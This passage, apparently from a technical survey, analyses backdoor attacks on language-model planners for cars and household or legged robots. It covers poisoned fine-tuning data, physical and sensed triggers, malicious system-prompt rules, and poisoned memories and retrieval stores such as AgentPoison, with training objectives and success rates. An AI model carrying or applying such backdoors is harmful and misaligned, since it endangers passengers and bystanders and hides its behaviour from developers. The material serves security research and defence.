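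It is also unclear whether the planners learned the meaning of the inserted sentences or only a phrase in them. The prompt used to generate the sentences gives four examples, all containing the words "gray trash bin", so a planner that reacted only to those three words could do just as well. The duck experiment suggests that a reworded description might work too, but a fair test would need descriptions that avoid the original words.

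Another weakness is that the near-miss scenes vary the colour, the object or both, but never move a grey bin out of the car's path. One of the four example sentences for the triggered tests places the bin on the right side of the road, where accelerating past it might be harmless. The false activation rates therefore don't show what a planner would do on a street where grey bins stand on the pavement for collection. If it reacted to all of them, the backdoor would soon be noticed.

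### The robot in the kitchen

For the household robot in VirtualHome, the trigger is any plan that involves the kitchen. When someone asks the robot to wash a dish, the GPT model first writes a normal program that walks to the kitchen and puts the plate in the sink. It then adds a comment reviewing the plan and, since the plan involves the kitchen, appends steps that fetch a knife and put it on the bed. The request doesn't have to mention the kitchen, because the model checks its own plan. The knife ended up on the bed in 85% of triggered trials. But VirtualHome has a fixed name for each room, so the word "kitchen" appears in every such plan, and the model could have learned to react to that word alone.

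The robot with this backdoor completed 67% of its clean tasks, compared with 40% for a robot with ordinary fine-tuning. These figures come from different tests, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they are not directly comparable. The other robots attempted ten standard tasks, with the goals that came with them. Six of those tasks involve the kitchen and would have activated the backdoor, so Jiao and colleagues tested the backdoored robot on 19 tasks outside the kitchen. They had GPT-4 create these tasks, ran GPT-4's own programs for them, and treated the resulting state of the house as the correct outcome.

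They report no false activation rate for the kitchen trigger. Even if it never activated falsely, the backdoor would be hard to hide, because an owner would soon notice the robot leaving a knife on the bed after most chores.

### A backdoor or a gap in training

Suppose a planner slows down for blue bins and mailboxes but accelerates at grey bins. Jiao and colleagues know why their planners do this because they wrote the training examples, but a developer who sees the same behaviour in a downloaded model doesn't know the cause. Someone may have planted a rule, or the training data may have included grey bins only at the kerb, where driving past them was correct.

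The definition of a backdoor depends on intention. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, defines a backdoor in conventional software as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security. The construct is present in the developer's view of the system and in the system as it runs, but absent from the user's expectations. By the same reasoning, a fault that exists in the running system but was never part of the developer's design is an accident. Zdziarski's *Backdoor* (2016) also requires intent, alongside tests of consent and access.

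An investigator cannot tell from a car's driving whether someone caused its behaviour deliberately. Thomas and Francillon suggest looking for evidence of intention in version-control logs or the differences between software versions. For a planner, the closest equivalent is the fine-tuning data and a record of who supplied it. The investigator's conclusion would depend on how the attacker wrote the examples. Forty-two scenes with plausible arguments for accelerating might look like careless labelling, but an invented rule about grey bins would be much harder to explain as a mistake. The reasoning formats that make the attack selective therefore also provide the best evidence that it was deliberate.

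Investigators can test selectivity without the training data. If a planner fails at grey bins because it has seen few bins in the road, it should handle blue ones and other near-miss scenes badly too. If it fails only at grey bins, and takes the same dangerous action every time, a planted rule is more likely. This isn't proof, because honest data can also produce narrow errors. If a fleet's recordings showed grey bins only at the kerb but included a few blue ones that had blown into the road, the planner might learn to ignore only the grey ones. Poor selectivity doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Before Jiao and colleagues added their three measures, GPT-3.5 with a planted rule accelerated in 96% of near-miss scenes, which would look to an outsider like a general inability to deal with obstacles.

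In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, without some knowledge of how the training data is structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Any detection method therefore has to make an assumption, and theirs is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. That assumption seems to fit a rare phrase, which the BALD planners learned perfectly, better than a scene, which most of them learned less reliably.

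A developer who has the suspect examples can test whether they caused the error by fine-tuning the same base model with and without them and comparing the results. This comparison cannot establish whether anyone meant to cause harm, because examples mislabelled by an honest annotator would produce the same difference. Jiao and colleagues do not report how often planners fine-tuned on clean data accelerate in the trigger scenes, so PaLM 2's 36% rate on nuScenes has no direct baseline. However, its 2% rate in near-miss scenes suggests that it is unlikely to accelerate at obstacles in general.

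Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't remove the suspect examples and retrain it. They can compare it with a model from a supplier they trust, but two separately trained models will disagree in some scenes even if neither has a backdoor. In theory, the comparison may also find nothing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that look exactly like honestly trained ones and respond only to inputs made with a secret key. A trigger such as a grey bin needs no key, so anyone can use it by putting a bin in the road, just as anyone can exploit an ordinary flaw.

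A test driver may well meet a trigger such as a grey bin by chance, whereas *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that finding a phrase trigger through testing means guessing it. But a single bad decision near a bin looks like the kind of error that test drives turn up all the time. The developer would probably add some examples of braking for grey bins and keep using the model. That would be reasonable if the cause were a gap in the training data, but if someone planted the rule, the same person could have planted others.

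## Objects, ground contact and past actions as triggers

A sensed trigger is something a machine perceives or does that activates a backdoor without anyone adding to the machine's text input. It might be a football in front of a car, a vase on a table, rough ground under a robot's feet or a series of movements the robot has just made. The planners that Jiao and colleagues tested were given a sentence mentioning a grey bin, whereas a planner that takes camera images has to recognise the bin in them.

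Some attacks use an object as the trigger but don't need the planner to recognise it. In TrojanRobot, a malicious vision module elsewhere in the robot's software responds to the object. In the contextual attack of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the planner writes a program that responds to the object.

### Why objects are harder to learn than words

An object rarely produces the same pixels twice, whereas a language model turns a given word into the same numbers every time. A football 40 metres away covers a sixteenth of the image area that it covers at 10 metres, and its appearance also changes with the light, the angle and anything blocking part of it. The attacker needs training images that include this variety, and the model has to learn what they have in common.

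Wang and colleagues tested graffiti and translated questions as triggers in the same two driving models at the same poisoning rates, so the results can be compared directly. When 2.5% of the training data contained the trigger, graffiti alone succeeded in 10% of triggered trials on the smaller model and 5% on the larger one, while a change of language succeeded in 60% and 95%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, graffiti succeeded in 65% and 20% of trials, and the change of language succeeded in all of them. An image generator painted the graffiti onto walls in different styles and places, so the models had no fixed pattern to memorise.

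Varied appearance is only part of the explanation. A small patch that looked the same in every image averaged just 28% on the smaller model and 37% on the larger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' image encoder, which they left unchanged during training and which they argue tends to suppress small, meaningless patterns. If they are right, an attacker would do better with an object the encoder already distinguishes, such as a knife or a balloon, than with an arbitrary mark. The test sets were probably too small to rank the visual triggers, but the language trigger's advantage is too large to be due to chance.

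Wang and colleagues also say their combined backdoor activates only when the graffiti and the translated question appear together. They measured false activation on clean inputs, which contain neither. Since the change of language works so well as a trigger on its own, a model trained on the pair may respond to the translated question without any graffiti.

### A football in the road

The best-known attack of this kind on a driving model is BadVLMDriver, described in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024). In one scenario, when a football appears in the street, the model advises the car to accelerate, possibly towards the children who were playing with it. The attacker is a company or individual who supplies the model and therefore controls its training.

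To build the poisoned examples, Ni and colleagues took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes and had an image-editing model add the trigger object to each one. The clean driving model then looked at the edited image and wrote down the safe action. A separate language model replaced that action with "accelerate suddenly" or "brake suddenly" and left the rest of the answer alone. Each edited image also had a counterpart, which was the original image with the clean model's original answer. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors on the two groups:

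$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha \sum_{\text{edited}} \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}, i)\; -\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{original}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, i)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $i$ is the question about what to do, and $y$ is the answer. The hats mark the edited image and the malicious answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the backdoor gets. Values of $\alpha$ between one sixth and two thirds gave the best balance between success and false activation.

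The models were LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023. An attack succeeds when the model's answer recommends the attacker's manoeuvre. These are the results for sudden acceleration on 1,000 nuScenes images that Ni and colleagues kept out of training:

| Trigger object | LLaVA-1.5, attack success | LLaVA-1.5, false activation | MiniGPT-4, attack success | MiniGPT-4, false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
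| Traffic cone | 87.6% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 0.0% |
| Balloon | 89.5% | 1.1% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Football | 65.2% | 0.5% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| Rose | 70.1% | 1.8% | 60.7% | 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 57.8% | 2.1% | 64.7% | 0.0% |

Sudden braking gave similar figures, with success between 57.1% and 89.3% and false activation of at most 3.7%. The paper contains two results for the balloon and acceleration on LLaVA-1.5, 89.5% and 83.3%, apparently from the same set-up, so differences of a few points between objects mean little.

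The backdoor was selective mainly because the training data paired edited images with clean ones. When Ni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the edited images alone, the football backdoor activated in every triggered image and every clean one. Using a language model to rewrite the poisoned answers also helped. When every poisoned answer was the same handwritten sentence, the football backdoor for acceleration succeeded 97.3% of the time but also activated in 82.7% of clean images. The model probably learns a single fixed sentence so easily that it starts to produce it everywhere.

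The same editing program produced the training images and the triggered test images, so the model might have learned to detect traces of editing instead of footballs. Ni and colleagues therefore tested LLaVA-1.5 on real photographs too, including 100 of people holding balloons, and it recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of those. This makes the editing explanation unlikely. However, they took some of these photographs and collected others online, so the pictures may differ from nuScenes images in more than the balloon. Photographs of the same people without balloons would have been a proper control.

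The low false activation rates were measured on ordinary driving images, not on scenes with objects that resemble the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would advise if it saw a basketball instead of a football. There is also no figure for how often the clean models recommend the target actions on the edited images. That rate is probably close to zero for acceleration, but even a sound planner might recommend braking hard for a football.

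The backdoored LLaVA-1.5 scored within half a percentage point of the clean one on two standard visual question-answering benchmarks. Those benchmarks test general image understanding, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the model's ordinary driving advice remained as good. The experiments also covered only the written advice, which no real or simulated car acted on. A controller with its own collision check might have rejected it.

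### Reflections that delay an answer

A backdoor can endanger a car by delaying the model's answer, even if the answer is still correct. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a long, irrelevant passage before their answer whenever a faint reflection appeared in the camera image. The passage was either the opening of a funny story or a notice that the model needed an update.

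They made the reflections by adding a second, filtered picture to the original:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \alpha\,(x_R \otimes k)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the driving image, $x_R$ is a picture of an object such as a bicycle or a bird, and $k$ is a filter that makes the object look like a reflection. The strength $\alpha$ varied between 0.1 and 0.3. Liu and colleagues added reflections to 10% of the training images, only in the front-camera view, and fine-tuned Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion) to answer questions about driving scenes.

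The attack succeeds if the model writes the long passage. It was much weaker than BadVLMDriver, with success rates from 0% to 45.8% on Qwen2-VL and from 13.4% to 42.9% on LLaMA-Adapter. On Qwen2-VL, the smaller model, success depended heavily on the content of the passage. With a reflected bird as the trigger, Qwen2-VL wrote the story in 0.1% of triggered trials and the update notice in 43.1%.

Attacks succeeded more often with more poisoned data. For a reflected bicycle and the update notice, LLaMA-Adapter's attack success rate rose from 2.9% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 70.9% at 20%. Some of these figures need checking, because the results for the story and the notice match to two decimal places at every poisoning rate except 10%. Two different passages are unlikely to produce identical results three times, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

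Liu and colleagues measured the delay in words, not seconds. With a motorbike reflection and the story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. The backdoor activated in only 28% of those trials, so if the other answers stayed the same length, each activation added about 186 words. At 50 words a second, the extra words would take almost four seconds to write, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 50 metres. The delay matters only if the car waits for the answer. A late answer would do less harm in the design Waymo describes, where a faster sensor system also feeds into the trajectory.

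Reflections are a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to control the timing. A model trained to react to a bicycle often reacted to a motorbike too, and sometimes to quite different objects. A backdoor trained on the front camera also worked on the rear camera, at 37% compared with 43% on the front. Windscreens and shop windows reflect things constantly, but the study reports no false activation rate, so we don't know how often ordinary glare would trigger the delay. The tests also used digital overlays, whereas a real reflection would shift as the car moved.

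### A household robot that changes its goal

The attacks on driving models change one answer at a time, whereas *BEAT* gives a household robot a new goal that it pursues over many steps, nine on average in successful attacks. In one simulated home, VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the robot abandons its task to pick up the knife and put it on the sofa. In another, EB-ALFRED, the trigger is a vase, which the robot picks up and drops on the floor.

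At each step, the model receives the user's instruction $q$, a written history $h_t$ of its actions and their results, and the current camera image $v_t$. It then chooses one action. The attacker wants the following policy:

$$\pi_b(c_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(c_t), & \text{until the object comes into view} \\ \pi_1(c_t), & \text{from that step on} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_t$ stands for the three inputs together, $\pi_b$ for the backdoored policy, $\pi_0$ for ordinary behaviour and $\pi_1$ for the attack. The switch is permanent. Because the model gets only the current image, it presumably relies on the written history to continue the attack after the robot has turned away from the knife.

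The training data starts with successful runs by several existing models in homes without the trigger object. In the malicious runs, a model performs an ordinary task until the knife appears, then a hand-programmed controller takes over and carries out the attack. The training set keeps only the steps of these runs that come after the takeover. Training then has two stages for the Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 models.

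The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on the ordinary and malicious steps together. It adjusts the model to make each recorded action $a$ more probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q,h,v)$$

This teaches the model how to do household tasks and how to carry out the attack, but not exactly when to switch between them.

The second stage is contrastive trigger learning, and it uses pairs of images. The researchers take the moment when the knife first appears, remove the knife from the simulated home and replay the same actions. The robot ends up in the same place with the same history, but without a knife in view. For the image with the knife, the attack action is the preferred one and the ordinary action is the rejected one. For the image without it, the preference is reversed. If $a^w$ is the preferred action and $a^l$ the rejected one, the training minimises

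$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a^w) - r(a^l)\,]\big) - \frac{\alpha}{|a^w|}\,\log p(a^w)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the model gives to an action, given the history and image, and $p_0(a)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made after the first stage. The log ratio $r(a) = \log\,(p(a)/p_0(a))$ measures how much more probable the action has become since then. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls when the model, compared with the frozen copy, shifts probability from the rejected action to the preferred one. The constant $\beta$ controls how sharply the term responds to this shift. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the probability of the preferred action high so that the model can still complete its tasks. The length of the preferred action's text is $|a^w|$.

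A short calculation shows why the pairs are effective. Let $m(v)$ be how far the model has shifted towards the attack action for image $v$, in the units that go into $\sigma$. For an image $v_+$ with the knife and its twin $v_-$ without it, the first term adds up to

$$-\log\sigma(m(v_+)) - \log\sigma(-m(v_-))$$

If the model ignores the image, $m$ is the same in both cases and this sum cannot fall below $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. It can approach zero only if $m$ is strongly positive with the knife and strongly negative without it. Since everything else in the pair is identical, only the knife can cause that difference. The near-miss scenes of Jiao and colleagues rely on the same principle, but there the model learned the distinction only after it was also spelled out in the reasoning.

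The table shows the effect of adding the second stage. The attack succeeds if the knife ends up on the sofa or the vase ends up on the floor. A false activation is a run in which the model writes malicious reasoning even though no trigger object has appeared.

| Test | Model | Clean success: ordinary training / first stage / both stages | Attack success: first stage / both stages | False activation: first stage / both stages |
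|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAB-OmniGibson | Qwen2-VL-7B | 17% / 10% / 18% | 47.6% / 77.9% | 7.0% / 0% |
| VAB-OmniGibson | InternVL3-8B | 19% / 11% / 23% | 46.5% / 74.1% | 50.0% / 0% |
| VAB-OmniGibson | GPT-4o | 27% / 23% / not tested | 32.4% / not tested | 10.0% / not tested |
| EB-ALFRED | Qwen2-VL-7B | 32% / 17% / 34% | 40.2% / 59.2% | 22.5% / 0% |
| EB-ALFRED | InternVL3-8B | 24% / 16% / 26% | 69.0% / 80.8% | 81.3% / 0% |
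| EB-ALFRED | GPT-4o | 36% / 14% / not tested | 55.8% / not tested | 19.5% / not tested |

After the first stage alone, InternVL3 activated the backdoor in 81.3% of EB-ALFRED runs that had no vase. The second stage eliminated these false activations and raised attack success in all four tests. Clean success also recovered, to slightly above that of a model with ordinary training, but the differences of one to four runs out of 100 are too small to show that the backdoor improves the robot.

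The stages serve different purposes. Without the first stage, Qwen2-VL switched at almost exactly the right moments on VAB-OmniGibson, but it put the knife on the sofa less often and completed only 3% to 4% of its ordinary tasks.

Even the fully trained agents fail at most ordinary tasks, and the best clean success rate for a backdoored model in the table is 34%. Like the household robot of Jiao and colleagues, these robots carry out the attack far more reliably than those tasks. *BEAT* therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise a visual trigger and follow it with a long series of actions, but not that the trigger can stay hidden in a robot somebody would use, because none of these agents performs well enough.

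The zero false activation rate should also be compared with the near-miss tests of Jiao and colleagues. The test homes without a trigger had no knife, and the training pairs differed in whether a knife was present. A robot that also reacted to scissors or a letter opener could still have a false activation rate of zero if the test homes contained neither. In EB-ALFRED, several different vases activated the backdoor, so that model had learned something broader than one object's appearance, though not necessarily the category "vase".

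VAB-OmniGibson makes recognition easier by drawing labelled boxes around objects in the camera image. In EB-ALFRED, which has no such boxes, most failed attacks occurred because the robot did not react to a vase that was small or partly hidden. In VAB-OmniGibson, the robot sometimes noticed the knife but then failed to reach or grasp it.

The paper doesn't explain how many runs the attack success rates are based on. Each test had 100 triggered scenarios, but a rate of 77.9% can't come from exactly 100 runs. Perhaps the researchers left out runs in which the robot never came within sight of the object. That would be a reasonable way to measure the backdoor, but it would overstate how often a robot in one of these homes carries out the attack.

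The researchers put knives in bathrooms, gardens, garages, hallways and supermarkets to test whether the robot had merely learned where knives usually lie. Across 27 tasks in these five scenes, the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 77.9% because it counts activations whether or not the knife reached the sofa.

GPT-4o went through only the supervised stage because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support preference training with images at the time. The usual mixture of data produced no successful attacks, even with equal amounts of malicious and ordinary data, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training. A further round of training focused on the moment of switching raised attack success to 32.4% and 55.8%, but clean success on EB-ALFRED fell from 36% to 14%. A customer who compared that model with an honestly trained one would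 notice the loss. GPT-4o was the largest model in the study and the only one whose owner controlled the training method, so we can't tell from its results how well the full attack would work on a commercial model.

An object's state, such as whether a drawer is open, can also be a trigger. *FlowHijack* uses such triggers in models that output a robot's movements directly.

### Rough ground underfoot

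A legged robot can receive a trigger through its feet. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) put a dense patch of small stones or low spikes on the floor of a simulated room. The room also contains a green sphere as a harmless target and a blue cylinder that represents a person. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, explores the room. After it walks over the patch, its planner starts choosing destinations near the cylinder.

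The planner is a version of Qwen3-VL. It receives a map of the room, a list of possible destinations, a record of objects detected by the camera and a summary of the forces on the feet. It picks a destination, and other software plans the path and moves the legs. The force summary is structured text, so the planner does not sense the ground directly. But the robot's own software writes the summary, so the attacker needs to change only the floor to alter it.

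Foot forces vary a lot even in normal walking. A program therefore keeps an estimate $B_t$ of what walking on flat ground looks like and compares it with a short window of recent measurements $W_t$:

$$\Delta p_t = \phi(W_t; B_t)$$

The function $\phi$ calculates how rough the contact was, how sharp its largest peak was, how many small spikes occurred and how unevenly the legs carried the load. If the results pass a set of thresholds, the program marks a possible trigger and keeps the mark briefly in case the planner makes its next decision a moment later. Starting, stopping and rubbing against a wall can produce the same mark, so the planner has to learn which marks come from the patch.

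Zhang and colleagues collected 2,686 examples, of which 124 came from the patch. Another 1,311 were false triggers, such as collisions and abrupt stops, and the rest were ordinary walking. They paired only the patch examples with the malicious answer and repeated each of those six times in the training set.

The test used 240 single decisions, 80 in each of three groups. The planner behaved correctly in 79 of the ordinary cases and 74 of the false-trigger cases, and it chose a destination near the cylinder in 61 of the true-trigger cases. A planner that reacted to every rough contact would have failed most of the false-trigger cases, so this one had learned a more specific trigger.

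It is less certain what the model learned. In the room with the patch, an example counted as a true trigger if the robot was on the patch and as a false trigger if it was elsewhere. The planner's map may reveal the robot's position, so the model could have associated the attack with part of the room instead of the contact pattern. Moving the patch would show which association it learned.

Zhang and colleagues also don't explain where the 80 true-trigger test cases came from. They describe these cases as held out, but the training set contained 744 malicious examples, which is exactly six copies of each of the 124 originals. If some of the test cases were also in the training set, the 61 correct cases partly reflect memorization.

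A walking robot makes many decisions, so each of the three outcomes is more likely over a whole walk than in a single decision. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot crossing the patch gives the backdoor several chances to activate. If successive decisions were independent, three chances would raise the probability from 76% to nearly 99%. Under the same assumption, a false-trigger rate of 6 in 80 would give a probability of about 54% that ten false-trigger events activate the backdoor at least once. If the single error in 80 ordinary cases reflected the true rate, about 72% of walks with 100 decisions would include at least one wrong destination. These are only rough illustrations, because real decisions are not independent and one error is a weak basis for a rate, but they show that a robot with 98.75% accuracy on single decisions can still misbehave often.

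The researchers also ran the complete system in simulation. In some runs the robot crossed the patch and turned towards the cylinder, which shows that a wrong destination can lead to wrong movement. They report no success rate because the robot did not always cross the patch and the simulator sometimes stalled.

### The robot's own past actions

Two of the same researchers worked on *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack whose trigger is a sequence of the robot's own movements. A language model directly controls a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way out of a room. The model receives a summary of the openings detected by a laser scanner and a list of the robot's recent actions, and it returns one movement command. The trigger is a clockwise turn, then a sidestep to the right, then a sidestep to the left, after which the robot stops.

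The attacker in this scenario sells the controller as an online service and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the customer never sees. The malicious rule is simply one of those instructions. If $T$ is the trigger sequence and $H_t$ the list of recent actions, the rule is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_{\text{malicious}}, & \text{if } T \subseteq H_t \\ \text{the ordinary choice}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

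The attack involves no training, so the model's weights don't change. It still counts as a backdoor if the prompt is treated as part of the planner, as it must be for attacks that poison demonstrations to count. But the model only has to read a rule in plain language and check whether a list contains three items.

Obidov and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Gemma-3-27B on three robots in rooms with one, two or four doors. Each of the 27 combinations of model, robot and room had ten triggered and ten ordinary trials. An attack counted as successful if the robot was still in the room after four minutes. Across all combinations, the attack succeeded in 269 of 270 triggered trials. In the one exception, the robot started so close to the door that it left before the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the robot left the room in 240 of 270 trials.

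Those 240 escapes also provide a baseline for the attack. The robot failed to leave in 11% of ordinary trials, and the same failure in a triggered trial would have counted as a successful attack. The attack's success rate of almost 100% is still far higher. The tests didn't include a controller without the malicious rule, so it is unclear whether the rule itself caused some of the 30 ordinary failures.

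A bigger limitation is that the robot never performed the trigger sequence. The experimenters inserted it into the action history by hand after 20 steps. This tests whether the model follows the rule, but not how often a robot would make those three movements in normal use. In the paper's example prompt, the robot could not produce the sequence, because the permitted actions include "turn_right" but not "Turn Clockwise", which the trigger requires. The actual experiments may have used matching names.

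An attacker would find it difficult to choose the sequence of actions, because a common one would stop the robot during the customer's first tests and a very rare one might never occur. Obidov and colleagues want a sequence that is rare but plausible, but they don't measure either property. A sidestep to the right followed by one to the left returns the robot to where it was, so a competent controller would seldom do it without a reason. Someone near the robot might provide that reason by moving obstacles into its path. Like a football or a patch of stones, this trigger would then require physical access to the robot's surroundings, but it would leave no suspicious object for an investigator to find.

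## Poisoned memories, knowledge bases and function libraries

A knowledge trigger is a stored record that activates a backdoor when the system retrieves it and adds it to the planner's prompt. The record may be in a memory, which the system builds from its own past cases, or in a knowledge base, which people compile. An attacker who plants such a record doesn't need to alter the planner's input during a drive, because the retrieval software inserts the record. An attacker can similarly exploit a function library, the collection of software tools that a planner can call, because the planner reads each tool's description before choosing one.

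### Retrieval and decision

A poisoned record has no effect while it sits in the store. The system has to retrieve it, and the record then has to change the planner's decision. *MemVenom* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, makes the same point about poisoned memories there. If $R$ is the event that the system retrieves the record, then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(R \mid q+t)\;\Pr(a^* \mid R,\,q+t)$$

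Here $q+t$ is again the situation with the trigger, and $a^*$ is the attacker's decision. The first factor depends on the retriever, the software that compares the current situation with the stored records. The second depends on the language model.

The product leaves out trials in which the planner makes the decision the attacker wants without the record. These trials matter most when the attacker wants a sudden stop, which planners often choose for good reasons.

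In discussing *Hidden in Memory*, an attack on software assistants, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a rate measured only when the poisoned record is already in memory is not the success rate of the whole attack.

### A true record with a trigger phrase in it

In the retrieval attack of Jiao and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes a model to follow a planted rule when a certain phrase appears in an example in the prompt. The attacker then publishes the model and adds a few records containing the phrase to the victim's store. Each record describes a particular scene and is factually and logically correct apart from the phrase. When the car meets a similar scene, the retriever fetches the record and adds it to the prompt, where the phrase activates the backdoor and the planner follows the planted rule.

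An attack that plants false statements in a knowledge base needs text that both attracts the retriever and misleads the model, and Jiao and colleagues note that these aims can conflict. The attacker can avoid this conflict by writing a scene description solely to be retrieved and using a separate phrase to trigger the malicious decision. Because fine-tuning ties that decision to the phrase and not to any one scene, the attacker can also choose new target scenes after publishing the model.

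Jiao and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, to fetch the single record closest to the current description. The test they report under nuScenes used 31 descriptions of simulated scenes with a grey bin in front of the car. The store held three poisoned records and 25 ordinary ones. Whenever the retriever fetched a poisoned record, the planner made the dangerous decision, but the retriever did so in only 35.5% of cases:

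$$0.355 \times 1.00 = 0.355$$

The retriever chose a poisoned entry in 11 of the 31 cases. This rate is the same for GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 because the retriever made its choice before the language model was involved. The paper's abstract claims nearly 100% success, but in this test that is true only of the cases in which the retriever chose a poisoned entry. There were only 11 such cases per model, and 11 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 76%.

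The retriever also had only 28 records to choose from, so a random pick would have returned a poisoned one 11% of the time. A planner in regular use might have thousands of ordinary records, any of which could match the scene better than the attacker's.

The attack worked much better in HighwayEnv, where the target scene was a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, directly ahead of the car. Overall success, including retrieval, was 100% for GPT-3.5, 96.8% for LLaMA-2 and 95.2% for PaLM 2. HighwayEnv doesn't simulate car makes or hazard lights, so the researchers presumably wrote these details into the text descriptions. In VirtualHome, the robot put the knife on the bed in every triggered trial and completed 40% of its ordinary tasks, the same share as a robot with ordinary fine-tuning.

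The backdoored driving models mostly kept their performance on ordinary scenes. The exception was PaLM 2 on nuScenes, which got 72% of them right, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Jiao and colleagues give no false activation rate for this attack. The rate would depend largely on the retriever. If the retriever fetched the Mazda record for a blue Ford with its hazard lights on, the phrase would still enter the prompt, and the planner would probably react as it would to the Mazda.

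### Why a specific scene is easier to retrieve

The vector for a street description reflects the weather, the road, the traffic and the car's speed as well as the bin. An ordinary record about a wet street with parked cars may therefore be closer to the current scene than a poisoned record about a bin on a dry street. A record with several unusual details, such as the make and colour of a car and the state of its lights, gives the retriever more to match, and ordinary records are unlikely to share those details.

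Jiao and colleagues conclude that reliable retrieval depends mainly on specific scenes. Their evidence fits this, but the two tests also differ in other ways. HighwayEnv's descriptions are template sentences, which vary much less than the prose GPT-4 wrote for the bin scenes, so an unusual detail would stand out more in HighwayEnv.

A specific scene also occurs less often. If a share $p$ of a fleet's decisions involve the target scene, the expected number of successful attacks in $N$ decisions is

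$$N \cdot p \cdot \Pr(R \mid q+t)\cdot \Pr(a^* \mid R,\,q+t)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a grey bin blocks the lane in one decision in 10,000, and that a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on is directly ahead in one decision in 10 million. Over 100 million decisions, the bin would cause about 3,550 attacks despite the poor retrieval, and the Mazda would cause ten. The common scene is better for an attacker who wants accidents anywhere in the fleet, but one who wants to harm a particular passenger can choose the rare scene and stage it by parking the right car in the road. The rare scene also makes the backdoor less likely to activate during test drives. But the target car's perception system would have to report the make and the lights, and a description like "a stationary red car" might not retrieve the record.

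### A phrase that leads to its own record

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attack a planner without training any language model. The attacker adds records to the store, each with a trigger phrase in its key. When the planner's query contains the same phrase, the retriever fetches those records, and the language model imitates the decisions in them. The attack depends on finding a phrase that strongly affects which records the retriever fetches.

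The vectors that the retriever compares are points in an embedding space, and the attacker wants the phrase to move every query into a region with no ordinary records in it. Let $E$ be the model that computes the points, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ the centres of the clusters that the ordinary keys form, $Q$ a sample of ordinary queries, and $q\oplus x$ a query with the phrase $x$ added. Chen and colleagues define two quantities to minimise:

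$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N\,|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert$$

The first term falls as queries containing the phrase move away from the ordinary clusters, and the second falls as they move closer to their own average, $\bar{E}(x)$. The poisoned keys also contain the phrase, so they land in the same small region and become the nearest neighbours of any query that contains it. Queries without the phrase don't move, so they still retrieve ordinary records.

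The phrase must also read naturally in the query and make the language model likely to choose the attacker's action once it has seen the poisoned records. The search starts with a phrase that a language model suggests for the task. It then replaces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, shortlists replacements by how much they should reduce the two quantities, and keeps the best candidates that meet both constraints. The phrase it found for driving reads like a slightly ungrammatical reminder to be careful.

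Chen and colleagues tested the attack on Agent-Driver, a planner that uses a memory of about 23,000 driving experiences. They added 20 poisoned records, less than 0.1% of the memory, and used 250 test cases. The target action was a sudden stop. The poisoned records were real experiences in which stopping had been the right decision, with only the phrase added. As in the attack of Jiao and colleagues, someone checking the records for bad driving advice would find none. The language model wrongly associates the phrase with stopping because every example that contains it ends in a stop.

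The study reports separate success rates for retrieval, for the decision once the records are retrieved, and for the final effect. Retrieval counts as successful only if every record fetched is poisoned. Chen and colleagues chose this strict standard partly because Agent-Driver has a language model select the most relevant of the fetched records. The final effect is a planned path that deviates from the correct one by more than a set amount over the next three seconds. The table also gives the product of the first two rates.

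| Language model | Retriever training | Retrieval | Decision once retrieved | Product of the two | Deviating path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | End-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | End-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% |

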